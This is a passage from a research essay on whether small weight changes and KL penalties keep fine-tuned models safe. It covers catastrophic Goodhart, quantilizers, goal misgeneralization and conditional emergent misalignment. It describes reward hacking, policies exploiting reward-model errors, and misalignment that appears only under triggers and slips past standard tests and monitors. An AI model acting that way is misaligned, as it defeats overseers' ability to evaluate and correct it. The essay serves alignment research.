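Sehanobish and Lovering asked whether it matters which parameters one trains. They froze matrix A of a low-rank adapter at random values, set matrix B to zero and trained only a chosen set of entries in B. For their smaller models, they trained 10,000 of about 20 million adapter parameters, or 0.05 percent. They chose the entries either at random or by running some examples through the untrained adapter and picking those whose gradients were large or consistently pointed the same way.

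With supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate written answers, the choice of entries hardly mattered. Qwen2.5-1.5B's average on seven benchmarks rose from 53.0 percent to 61.6 with random entries, 61.9 with consistently signed ones and 62.4 with the whole adapter. The result was very different with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores a group of answers to the same question and favors those that do better than the rest. The figures below are percentages of correct answers on two sets of mathematics problems.

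| Model and test | Before training | Random entries | Chosen entries | Whole adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 9.5 | 9.8 | 64.2 | 62.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 53.6 | 55.2 | 74.8 | 74.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, GSM8K | 70.4 | 67.9 | 73.9 | 74.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 43.6 | 50.2 | 50.8 | 50.8 |

The weights in the random subsets did move. Sehanobish and Lovering compared the 25 tokens that each Qwen model ranked most likely before and after training. These lists stayed almost the same with random entries, although the total change in the weights was similar to the change that transformed the model when training used chosen entries. The sizes matched only roughly, since individual chosen entries moved 1.4 to 2.1 times as far as random ones. The results differed much more, with the first model gaining 0.3 points with random entries and 54.7 with chosen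 ones.

Sehanobish and Lovering attribute the difference between the two kinds of training to how consistent the gradients are. Under supervised fine-tuning, gradients at different steps pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine between 0.61 and 0.85 depending on the model, so almost any subset of weights was repeatedly pushed in the same direction. Under reinforcement learning, the cosine was close to zero, so most weights moved back and forth and only a few were pushed consistently in one direction. The last row of the table is an exception, and instruction-tuned models generally showed smaller differences.

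In the LLaMA2-13B experiment described earlier, resetting a single weight wrecked the model's ability to predict text, which shows that how far the weights move can have almost no bearing on how much the behavior changes. But that change simply broke the model. Emergent misalignment is closer to a more worrying case, in which the model remains fluent but pursues different goals.

### Random changes around a trained model

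Random changes to a model's weights can improve it too, not just changes in special directions. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, added random noise to every weight of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, 1,000 times for each model, and tested each altered copy. The noise rarely improved the small models. In larger models, a larger share of the random changes raised accuracy by any given margin, and on some tasks most of them did.

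Gan and Isola tested 500 random changes on seven tasks, including arithmetic puzzles, programming, story writing and chemistry. A change that helped most with one task tended to hurt performance on others, and this specialization also increased with model size. By trying thousands of changes, keeping the 50 best copies and choosing each answer by a vote among them, the researchers matched or beat standard reinforcement learning in most of their comparisons.

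Formatting and voting account for part of these gains. On GSM8K, the method brought Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to 86.7 percent accuracy. Altered copies of the model newly solved 12.3 percent of the problems. On another 19.0 percent, the original model had already found the answer, and the copies only put it in the format that the checker required. A single altered copy also did substantially worse than 50 copies voting together.

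The changes were also large. The noise had a typical size of 0.005 per weight, which for a model with 3 billion weights gives a total distance of about 0.005 × √(3 × 10⁹), or 274. The round of fine-tuning in *Altair-Nidhogg* moved a different model by 6.34. So random changes do affect behavior when they are large enough, but they may have to move the weights roughly 40 times as far as a trained change does.

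Besides their result on how much the best of many random changes can gain, Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko prove one that supports the hope that side effects will be narrow. If the model responds linearly, then however many random changes someone tries, the one that helps a chosen task most moves the model no further along any unrelated direction than a single random change would. But the response may not be linear at the noise level Gan and Isola used, which was about 50 times larger than the level at which Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko found it to be nearly linear. Emergent misalignment also suggests that tasks that look unrelated to a person can share a direction inside the model.

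### Experiments that measure both size and effect

The cleanest way to put a price on distance is to compare a trained change with random changes of the same length in the same model. *What a Weight Update Buys* (2026) does this with a ratio called leverage:

leverage = (KL divergence from the trained change) / (KL divergence from a random change of equal size).

Both divergences are calculated with the quadratic approximation for small changes, so a random change would have to be 10 times as long to have the same effect as a change with a leverage of 100.

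The size of the weight change varies greatly between stages of training. In the models examined in *What a Weight Update Buys*, direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, moved the weights by 0.01 to 0.1 percent of their norm. Supervised fine-tuning moved them by around 10 percent, far more than in the fine-tuned models described earlier, and a stretch of pretraining moved them by a third. Yet on ordinary prose, the net change over 30,000 to a million steps of pretraining had a leverage of about 1, meaning that per unit of distance it affected the outputs no more than noise would.

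*Teaching Time Without Losing General Retrieval* (2026) compared 82 fine-tuned versions of a video-search embedding model, which turns text and video into lists of numbers so that a computer can match them. How well a version kept its general search ability correlated strongly with how close its outputs stayed to the original model's (0.92), and much less strongly with how far its weights moved (−0.47). Controlling for output closeness shrank the correlation with weight distance to −0.22, and the data were consistent with no link at all. Adding a training term meant to preserve the old abilities changed the direction of the weight change but left its size about the same.

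As expected, similar outputs go with similar search results. More usefully, engineers could keep the old abilities without making the weight change any smaller, so measuring distance in weights would not have revealed the improvement.

*Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) offers less rigorous evidence of how much the location of a change can matter. Fine-tuning changed the final stored weights of two 120-billion-weight models by about 0.003 percent each, but their benchmark gains differed. One model stored components called shared experts in a coarse 4-bit format. The update to those weights was too small to survive rounding, so they did not change. In the model with finer storage, the same components accounted for 43 percent of the total change. The models also differed in other ways, so this does not prove that the missing update caused the difference in gains.

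In *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models*, Lee, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared six base models with their reasoning-trained versions, layer by layer. They used a brain-imaging technique that places each part of a network on a scale by how similar its activity is to that of other parts. Training shifted some layers along this scale much more than others. The shifts were unrelated to how much each layer's weights had changed, with a median rank correlation of −0.014 over 12 comparisons. These are shifts in internal representations, which can occur without any visible change in behavior. In *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (2026), three of four models reorganized internally during fine-tuning while their refusal rate for harmful requests stayed near 2 or 3 percent.

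In a further experiment, Lee, Yu and colleagues did measure behavior. They copied a block of neighboring layers from each reasoning-trained model into an instruction-tuned model of the same design, with no further training. Blocks chosen for their shift in representation raised accuracy by 3.2 to 5.1 percentage points on average, depending on the test. Blocks of the same width chosen because their weights had changed most did worse in all 18 comparisons. Anyone using the largest weight changes to find the part of a model that carries a new ability would therefore have looked in the wrong place. *Beyond Endpoint Gains* (2026), an audit of a medical fine-tune, likewise treats such measurements as a guide to which parts to test, not as evidence of what those parts do.

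### What marks out the sensitive directions?

The strongest argument that small changes are safe is that models are not sensitive to changes in most directions. When random subsets of weights moved during reinforcement learning, several models stayed almost exactly as they were. Many intended changes also affect only what their designers meant them to affect. Seven of 12 open models learned from insecure code without becoming consistently or occasionally misaligned on the broad benchmark. When Lee, Yu and colleagues transplanted their chosen layers, the receiving models still solved 91.9 percent of the problems they had solved before. But training follows the gradient toward whatever most affects the answers under training, rather than picking directions at random.

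One mark of a sensitive weight is a gradient that keeps the same sign from example to example. Sehanobish and Lovering could find such weights within 10 seconds, before any training. Removing the highest-scoring entries from a fully trained adapter also hurt accuracy more than removing the same number at random, which shows that the high-scoring weights affect accuracy. But the scores apply only to a given task and dataset, so nobody can use them to list in advance every direction in weight space that would change behavior nobody thought to test.

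Position in the network is a weaker clue. The selected entries clustered in the parts of each layer that write to the model's running internal state, and 70 to 98 percent lay in the first five layers. In *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, more than half of the change fell in the last third of the model, and the useful blocks that Lee, Yu and colleagues found lay at different depths in different models. These studies measured different things, but they give no reason to expect important changes to share a common location.

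Misalignment also seems unlikely to have one common direction in a model's internal activity. In 2025 Soligo and colleagues compared models trained on different bad datasets and found that misalignment corresponded to nearly the same direction in each, with cosines mostly above 0.8. Li and colleagues confirmed this for datasets that share a format. In one model, the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice had a cosine of 0.77, but those for bad medical advice and insecure code were almost unrelated, with a cosine of −0.04. Suppressing the insecure-code direction in the model trained on bad medical advice made its misalignment worse. A monitor built around one known direction could therefore miss misalignment that arises from other data.

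The most promising explanation is that a model learns in pretraining to predict text by many kinds of author, including careful engineers and malicious ones, and fine-tuning may only have to shift the balance between them. This would explain why a handful of numbers can be enough, and it fits the finding by Wang and colleagues that the effect is controlled by particular internal features, which they associate with misaligned personas. Li and colleagues dispute the persona account because instructing a model to play an evil character did not produce the same pattern of distance from the training data. Both groups still attribute the behavior to what the base model learned before fine-tuning.

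Gan and Isola tested the role of pretraining in a network small enough to inspect. They trained it to continue curves such as straight lines, sine waves and square waves, and then added noise to its weights. With no pretraining, the noise barely changed the shape of the network's predictions. After pretraining on straight lines alone, the altered copies behaved much alike. After pretraining on many kinds of curve, noise of the same size made the network continue a single test signal in many different ways, most of them resembling curves from its training. On this evidence, the effect of a small change depends on what the model has already learned, and small changes to a model trained on most of what people have written can produce many different behaviors.

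## Does a limit on divergence rule out extreme behavior?

Because distance in weights is a poor guide to behavior, developers often limit changes in behavior directly, by penalizing departures from a reference policy. How much this protects depends partly on the reference policy, so we assume here that it is trustworthy and almost never does anything disastrous. (Whether a policy that only imitates trusted behavior stays trustworthy in new situations is a separate problem.) Any policy close to it would then seem to be safe as well.

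### The penalized objective

For a prompt x and a complete answer y, training with a KL penalty aims to maximize

E[r(x, y)] − β D(π‖π_ref),

where r is the proxy reward, π is the policy in training and π_ref is the reference policy. The coefficient β sets how much extra reward it takes to justify each nat of divergence. The best possible policy under this objective has a simple form, which Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, derive:

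π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Rearranging the objective for a given prompt gives β ln Z(x) − β D(π‖π*) for any π. Only the second term depends on π, and it reaches its maximum of zero when π = π*, so π* maximizes the objective.

The optimum is therefore the reference policy with its probabilities reweighted. Answers that the reference policy never gives keep a probability of zero. If one answer earns 1 more than all the others, its odds rise by a factor of exp(1/β). With β = 0.1, that factor is about 22,000, and an answer with a probability of one in a million under the reference policy rises to about 2 percent. With β = 0.05, the factor is 485 million, and the same answer rises to 99.8 percent. Halving β has the same effect as doubling every reward, so a value of β means little unless we also know the scale of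 the rewards.

### How likely can a rare event become?

A limit on the divergence itself gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on the reward. Suppose an event has probability q under the reference policy and p under the new one. The cheapest way to make that change is to scale up every answer that involves the event by one factor and scale down all the others by another. The divergence is then

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)].

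Setting this equal to the limit and solving for p gives the highest probability the event can reach.

| KL limit (nats) | Event that starts at one in a million | Event that starts at one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| 1 | 9.5% | 5.9% |
| 5 | 41% | 27% |
| 10 | 76% | 52% |
| 13.8 | 100% | 70% |

Even a limit of 0.01 nats lets the one-in-a-million event become about 1,600 times as likely. Making it certain requires a divergence of ln(1/q), where q is its starting probability, or 13.8 nats. An event a thousand times rarer requires only 6.9 nats more, because the required divergence depends on the logarithm of the starting probability. The 41 nats in the earlier example of a thousand-token answer are enough to guarantee an event that the reference policy produces once in 600 quadrillion answers.

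These figures are upper limits, and many policies with the same divergence stay far below them. One example is best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, calculate its divergence as ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 10 nats for n = 60,000. An answer with a one-in-a-million chance on each draw appears among 60,000 draws only about 5.8 percent of the time, so best-of-n can return it at most that often. The KL limit alone would allow 76 percent.

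### Rewards with heavy tails

Whether optimization would lead to extreme behavior within the limit depends on how the reward is distributed. Suppose an answer from the reference policy has a 1/t² chance of scoring above t, for any t of at least 1. The average score is then 2, and the chance of a score above a million is one in a trillion. Suppose a new policy raises that chance to one in 100,000 and otherwise behaves as before. Scores above a million average two million, so the change adds about 20 to the mean. The new policy's divergence from the reference policy is about 0.00015 nats.

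More extreme scores can raise the mean by the same amount with even less divergence. A policy that gives scores above a billion a probability of one in 100 million also adds about 20 to the mean, with a divergence of about 0.0000002 nats. If the tail is instead exponential, so that the chance of exceeding t is e⁻ᵗ, giving scores above a million a probability of one in 100,000 takes about 10 nats and adds only 10 to the mean. The divergence is roughly the event's new probability times the logarithm of one over its original probability. At a score of a million, that logarithm is about 28 in the first case and a million in the exponential case.

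Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, formalize this contrast in a series of theorems. They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true utility and X is the error. They call the distribution of a variable such as U heavy-tailed if, for every positive c, e^(ct) × P(U > t) grows without limit as t rises.

Theorem 1 shows that for any heavy-tailed distribution of scores U, another distribution can have an arbitrarily high mean and an arbitrarily small divergence from the original. The proof sets the total probability of scores above t to c/t. This adds at least about c to the mean, while the divergence is at most about (c/t) ln[1/P(U > t)]. Because the tail is heavy, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks toward zero as t rises with c fixed.

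Theorem 2 is the reassuring counterpart. If the original distribution is light-tailed, a limit on the divergence also limits the mean, and the mean returns to its original value as the divergence goes to zero. An inequality that Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use in their own proofs shows where the two cases part. For a divergence of K nats, an original mean of μ and any s > 0,

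gain in mean ≤ K/s + (1/s) ln E_ref[exp(s(r − μ))].

For a heavy-tailed reward, the expectation on the right is infinite for every s, so the inequality gives no limit. For a reward that follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, choosing the best s gives a limit of σ√(2K). With K = 10 nats, the average reward can rise by at most 4.5 standard deviations.

Theorem 3 extends the first theorem to language models. When a model writes, each new state is the text so far plus the chosen token, and the reward depends only on the finished text. Any reweighting of whole answers therefore corresponds to a policy that picks one token at a time, with the same total divergence. Kwa and colleagues combine this with Theorem 2. If true utility is light-tailed but errors make the proxy reward heavy-tailed, some policies have arbitrarily high proxy reward and almost no divergence from the reference policy,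 yet are no more useful than it is. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

The formula for the optimal policy also fails in this case. Z is infinite for every β, so no optimal policy exists and the penalized objective can increase without limit.

"Catastrophic" here means that optimization achieves nothing, since the policy behaves like the reference policy almost all the time. But Theorem 1 also applies to harm. Even if only one in a trillion of the reference policy's answers could do enormous damage, a policy can do arbitrarily large average damage with almost no divergence from the reference policy, provided the damage has a heavy tail.

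Theorem 4 is more encouraging. If utility and error are independent and both light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, then the true utility of the optimal policy rises without limit as β goes to zero. The formula for the optimal policy contains exp((V + X)/β), which equals exp(V/β) times exp(X/β), so the policy favors high utility just as strongly as it would with no error. The error only uses up some of the divergence without raising utility. If utility and error follow bell curves with equal spread, half of any gain in proxy reward is a gain in true utility.

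Heavy-tailed error also causes trouble when a threshold replaces the KL penalty. The last two theorems cover this case, in which only answers whose proxy reward exceeds t are kept, and t is then raised. Theorem 5 shows that if the error is independent of utility and has a sufficiently heavy tail, the true utility of the remaining answers falls back to the average for all answers. This happens because a huge score almost always comes from a huge error rather than from a good answer with a moderate error. Theorem 6 shows that with a sufficiently light tail, utility rises without limit.

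### Would training find these policies?

Real reward models may not have heavy tails. A language model with a finite context can write only finitely many answers, so its rewards can't be heavy-tailed in the strict sense, and the practical question is whether they follow a heavy-tailed curve up to very large values. Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models available in 2024, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion weights. The smaller model's scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens roughly followed a bell curve, as did the larger model's scores for 16,000 texts from a chat model. The larger model's scores for random tokens were harder to interpret.

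In a search for strings that the larger model would overrate, the best one scored 2.24, compared with 0.33 for the chat model's usual output. But the chat model would write that string with a probability of only about e⁻¹³⁴⁰. Using it for 1 percent of answers would produce a divergence of 13.35 nats from the chat model and raise the average reward by about 0.02. If rewards followed a bell curve, the same divergence could raise the average by more than five standard deviations.

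These tests are encouraging but limited. They measured the proxy reward, not its error, and the search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings. Both models scored text, whereas an agent's reward may depend on events in the world. Kwa and colleagues give the example of stock trading, where returns are heavy-tailed. Clipping the reward to a fixed range would remove the heavy tail, but the agent would then receive the same reward for every loss beyond the limit, however large.

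Another reply is that training has to come across extreme answers before it can favor them. In the example with a tail of 1/t², the best of a million sampled answers would typically score around 1,000, and the chance that any of them scored above a million would be only one in a million. Such a score would be easy to flag among scores that average 2. Once the policy gave such answers with a probability of 0.00001, a sample of 100,000 answers would include about one.

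Ordinary reinforcement learning is therefore unlikely to reach the policies in Theorem 3 unnoticed, as long as someone checks for outliers. The argument would be weaker for a system that could work out which action earns an extreme reward and take it without having tried it before. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence would grow together than that divergence would shrink to zero.

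They are more worried about training that holds the divergence at a fixed level. Suppose a policy can vary the quality of its normal answers, how often it exploits an error in the reward, and how extreme each exploit is. At a fixed divergence, it can make its exploits more extreme only by exploiting less often or giving worse normal answers. Once exploits supply most of the reward, the policy loses less reward by giving worse normal answers than by exploiting less often. This argument is informal, but it applies to a common way of setting the penalty.

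The most hopeful result, Theorem 4, assumes that error is independent of utility, and it can fail with even a small departure from independence. Suppose the true quality of answers follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model makes errors with a standard deviation of 2 on answers within one standard deviation of average quality, and no errors on the rest. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. Yet the highest scores go to unexceptional answers with large errors, so selecting for ever higher scores never yields answers more than about one standard deviation better than average.

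### What happened when models pursued a flawed reward

The best-known experiments on this question date from 2022 and used models of the GPT-3 generation. Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion weights in place of human judges, which made the "true" score easy to measure. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion weights, to predict its preference labels, then optimized language models against these smaller models by best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning.

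The true score rose at first and then fell, even as the proxy score kept climbing. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fit the true score well:

- best-of-n: d(a − b d)
- reinforcement learning: d(a − b ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model, and larger reward models did better. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Under the formulas, best-of-n loses its entire gain at four times the divergence that gives its best score, and reinforcement learning loses its gain at about 7.4 times.

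If the errors had followed a bell curve and been independent of true quality, the true score would never have fallen. Kwa and colleagues suspect that answers with large errors tend to have features that people dislike. They also say that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavy tails, unlike the open models they tested.

At any given KL divergence, the policy had the same true score with a KL penalty as without it, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training settings. A penalty can keep a policy from going far past the peak in true score, but only if developers know roughly where the peak is. The peak's location also depends on the method, because reinforcement learning diverged far more than best-of-n for a similar improvement. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL to compare how hard different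 methods optimize. They add that a very small but well-targeted change could substantially alter behavior while keeping KL small.

The pattern also appears in methods that train a model directly on pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fit these methods, and that correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline.

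More recent work relates the best divergence to the amount of preference data. Aouad and colleagues assume that true rewards follow a bell curve and that developers learn about them from M comparisons between pairs of answers. If a share p of all answers is relevant to any given prompt, they prove that

gain in true reward ≤ σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The KL budget K should therefore grow roughly as ln(pM). A smaller budget forgoes some improvement, and a larger one mostly adds opportunities to exploit errors. In experiments testing how the gain depends on M, a 70-billion-weight model judged answers, and reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion weights were trained on 600 to 300,000 of its judgments. The best true gain rose linearly with √(ln M), and this fit explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation when the judgments were consistent. For the smallest reward model, ln M fit about equally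 well. The experiments selected or reweighted sampled answers and did not train a policy.

Taken literally, and assuming every answer is relevant to every prompt, this rule would give a budget of about 12.6 nats for 300,000 comparisons. That might be the right budget for avoiding overoptimization of average quality, but it would still allow training to raise the probability of a disaster from one in a million to 93 percent.

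### Capping the probability ratio

KL divergence is an average, so it can be small even when one rare event has become vastly more likely. A stricter rule would cap the ratio of every answer's probability to its probability under the reference policy. If the cap is 100, the probability of a one-in-a-million event can't rise above one in ten thousand, and average harm can't exceed 100 times the reference policy's average, even if the harm is heavy-tailed.

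*New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, introduced Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, a design that limits how much more likely any action can become than it was under the reference policy. A quantilizer ranks the reference policy's actions by reward, keeps a top share of them, and picks from that share in proportion to the reference policy's probabilities. If it keeps the top 1 percent, no action becomes more than 100 times as likely.

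In the heavy-tailed example, the top 1 percent of answers score above 10 and average 20. The quantilizer therefore gains 18, close to the gain of 20 from favoring scores above a million, without making any score more than 100 times as likely. But its KL divergence is ln 100, or 4.6 nats, about 30,000 times that of the policy that favors scores above a million. In this case, the more dangerous policy has a much smaller KL divergence from the reference.

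When good answers are fairly common, the cap reduces the average reward only slightly. If rewards follow a bell curve, the best policy under a cap of 100 draws only from the top 1 percent of answers and averages 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, while the best uncapped policy with the same divergence, 4.6 nats, averages 3.03. The cap has a much larger effect when good answers are rare. If the reference policy solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, a cap of 100 holds the success rate to 1 percent, whereas a divergence limit of 4.6 nats would allow about 57 percent. Because a cap restrains rare solutions as much as rare disasters, developers who want a model to acquire new abilities have a strong incentive to loosen it.

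The guarantee also depends on how rarely the reference policy causes disasters. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilization to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple. The choice is probably safe even if nobody has checked the apple, but the paper concludes that the approach "leaves a lot to be desired." If the reference policy caused a disaster once in 1,000 attempts, a 100-fold cap would allow a rate of 10 percent.

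How to train a quantilizer is an open problem, according to a comment in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization. Best-of-n sampling needs no further training and offers a similar guarantee, because it can't make any answer more than n times as likely as it is when the model is sampled once. But it has to generate n answers for every one it returns.

A KL penalty can also cap the probability ratio if the reward is bounded. When every reward lies between 0 and 1, the normalizing constant Z is at least 1, so the optimal policy makes no answer more than exp(1/β) times as likely as it was under the reference model, where β is the penalty's weight. The cap is 100 at a β of 0.217 and about 22,000 at 0.1. At 0.01 it is about 10⁴³, which offers no practical protection. The cap is guaranteed only for the exact optimum, which real training may not reach.

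### When a penalty preserves mistakes

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks each answer and typically gives a reward of exactly 0 or 1. Such programs sometimes accept wrong answers. The penalized optimum multiplies the probabilities of all accepted answers to a prompt by the same factor, so their ratios stay as they were in the reference policy. If the reference policy gives the correct answer 40 percent of the time and a wrong but accepted one 5 percent of the time, the correct answer remains 8 times as likely for every β. The optimum therefore doesn't remove this kind of reward hacking or make it more common relative to correct answers.

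Real training can do either. Li, Pandey and Chen trained a network with about 100,000 weights on 64 multiplication problems, allowing only 100 possible answers so that they could calculate every probability exactly. For each problem, the checker accepted one wrong answer as well as the correct one. Before reinforcement learning, the wrong answer's share of the probability on accepted answers averaged about 13 percent across problems.

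When every problem had a different accepted wrong answer, training without a KL penalty cut the share of wrong answers to 2.5 percent. The network uses the same weights for all the problems, so training on the 63 problems where an answer is rejected also makes it less likely on the one where it is accepted. With a KL penalty of β = 0.3, the share of wrong answers stayed at its starting level, and accuracy was 82.1 percent instead of 97.8.

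Inherited mistakes explain most of that loss. Even if the model gave only accepted answers, keeping their original proportions would have limited accuracy to about 87 percent. If the run reached its optimum, the penalty's strength explains the other 5 points. At β = 0.3, a reward of 1 multiplies an answer's odds by only 28, so the model still gives some answers that the checker rejects.

The result changed when all 64 problems accepted the same wrong answer. At the learning rate chosen for the main comparison, the average effect was too uncertain to support a conclusion. At three times that rate, training without a penalty raised the share of wrong answers in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points. Staying near the reference policy would have been better at that rate. Li, Pandey and Chen conclude that a penalty helps only when the reference policy's mix of accepted answers is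 better than the mix training would otherwise reach. Their experiment used a very small network and errors they had planted themselves, and they present the link to large language models as a hypothesis.

### How much do developers still use the penalty?

Aouad and colleagues describe a preset divergence budget as the consensus recipe from research on overoptimization. Training with verifiable rewards, however, often uses little or no KL term, according to Li, Pandey and Chen. Bounded rewards reduce the risk of this, since a score of 0 or 1 can't have the heavy tail that catastrophic Goodhart requires. But that bound doesn't apply to harm that the checker doesn't measure, and without a KL term the objective doesn't limit how much more likely a harmful but accepted answer can become.

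Even without an explicit penalty on divergence, proximal policy optimization, the reinforcement learning algorithm that Gao and colleagues used, discourages each update from moving the policy far from a recent version. They found that this restraint seemed to lead to less overoptimization than an explicit penalty, but they did not know why. As with trust-region methods, many such updates can still take the policy far from where it started.

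## Does closeness in training hold in new situations?

A KL penalty applies only to the inputs that come up in training. On any other prompt, the policy can depart from the reference policy without penalty, so two policies can have a measured divergence of zero and still behave in opposite ways on prompts outside training. The penalty also constrains rare prompts only weakly, since an average limit of 0.01 nats still allows a divergence of 100 nats on one prompt in 10,000.

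The penalty does not constrain a network's behavior on inputs not seen in training. But what the network learns on some prompts usually carries over to others, and experiments can show how far its behavior tends to stray on new ones.

### Many models fit the same training data

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on fresh data from the same source. In a classic experiment, they trained 50 copies of one image classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, changing only the random seed. On ordinary test images the copies averaged 75.9 percent accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of those images the average fell to 19.7 percent and the standard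 deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's ordinary score also predicted its score on corrupted images poorly, so picking the best performer on the standard test would not have helped find a copy that handled corruption well.

A second group of models was closer to modern fine-tuning. These 30 copies of a larger network started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in how fine-tuning began and in its random seed. Their spread on pixelated images was smaller than the first group's, at 0.8 points, but still several times their spread on ordinary images. Ten models trained to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina showed a similar pattern. Two of them were almost equally well calibrated on the four types of camera in the training data, but their calibration clearly differed on a fifth type that was not in the data.

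Sometimes the training data favor the wrong solution. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions, which did predict the diagnosis in its training images. Underspecification is a different fault. Good and bad solutions score the same, and which one training produces depends on chance. Improving performance on more data of the same kind can't remove this fault.

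### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

In reinforcement learning, a policy can keep its skills in a new situation but use them for the wrong purpose. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with the video game CoinRun. During training, the agent was rewarded only for reaching a coin, which always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged the enemies and obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end.

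Under their definition, goal misgeneralization occurs when a policy earns little reward in the new environment and its behavior there fits the pursuit of some goal better than it fits a policy with no goal. Unlike in reward hacking, the reward may have been correct throughout, but during training the policy earned the same reward whether its goal was to get the coin or to go right.

A maze experiment shows that training data may not specify the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time. The designers preferred that it choose the line, but nothing in training had settled whether color or shape mattered.

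More varied training can help. Placing the coin randomly in just 2 percent of the training levels greatly improved the CoinRun agent's behavior, but the researchers knew which two goals they had to separate. In a maze where the target was a piece of cheese, the agent kept using location as a guide until the region where the cheese could appear was quite large.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes training a policy to minimize its largest regret, where regret is how far the policy falls short of the best possible result in a given environment. The paper proves that goal misgeneralization can occur when training approximately maximizes average reward, but not when it minimizes the largest regret. If only one level in 10,000 places the coin away from the right-hand end, ignoring the coin barely lowers the average reward, even though it loses the whole reward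 on that level. Existing regret-based methods resisted misgeneralization better in simple grid worlds, although they didn't always find the policy the theory calls for. They also need a level generator that can produce levels where the intended and unintended goals differ.

Predicting which goal an agent will learn remains hard. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained agents through more than 100 sequences of training and tested each agent in over 250 unfamiliar environments. It notes that researchers know little about how such sequences shape behavior in new settings.

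### What happens in current language models

After pretraining, developers train a language model on many datasets, each meant to teach a particular behavior. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports that models also learn accidental patterns in these datasets, such as a link between the format of a question and the right kind of answer. Their search tool found unintended behaviors in Claude 4.5, GPT-5.1, Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3, including rejecting true statements when a question is in a certain format. The paper often traces these failures to datasets that were unbalanced or didn't fully specify the intended behavior.

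Ordinary monitoring can miss such changes. OpenAI reports that ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins, which began with its "Nerdy" personality, did not show up as a failed evaluation or a jump in a training metric. The habit later appeared in early tests of GPT-5.5 in Codex, the company's programming tool.

Emergent misalignment can go unnoticed in the same way. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful answers. Even when 90 percent of the mix was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the eight standard test questions less than 0.4 percent of the time, and GPT-4.1 less than 2.1 percent. The researchers then added an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which made the prompts resemble the code data. With only 20 percent insecure code in the mix, the rates were 22.3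 percent for GPT-4o and 31.2 percent for GPT-4.1.

The cue does not have to involve code. In another experiment, the training data were recipes, and only those with fish or seafood contained poison. A GPT-4o model trained on a mix with 20 percent poisonous recipes gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip rather than a road trip, 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned.

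These results also qualify the original work on emergent misalignment, in which a harmless educational reason for the insecure code seemed to prevent the problem. Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 trained on that educational data did become misaligned, but showed it when the test prompts contained similar educational cues. Models trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good behavior could pass the standard tests and still give misaligned answers to prompts with code-related cues. Such measures are still worth having because they often lower the rate of misbehavior even when the cue is present. But a developer who compared the repaired model with the original on everyday questions would probably conclude that the two were close.

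Some changes in behavior stay close to the subject of training. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) fine-tuned four models on well-behaved examples about gender equality, privacy or safety, and in each case the models behaved worse on related test prompts. Scores on the other subjects and on broad alignment tests barely changed. The main exception was Llama-3.2-3B, which gave misaligned answers about privacy 13 percent of the time after training on safety, compared with 31.2 percent after training on privacy. Narrow damage is less dangerous than broad damage, but it is harder to detect with a broad test.

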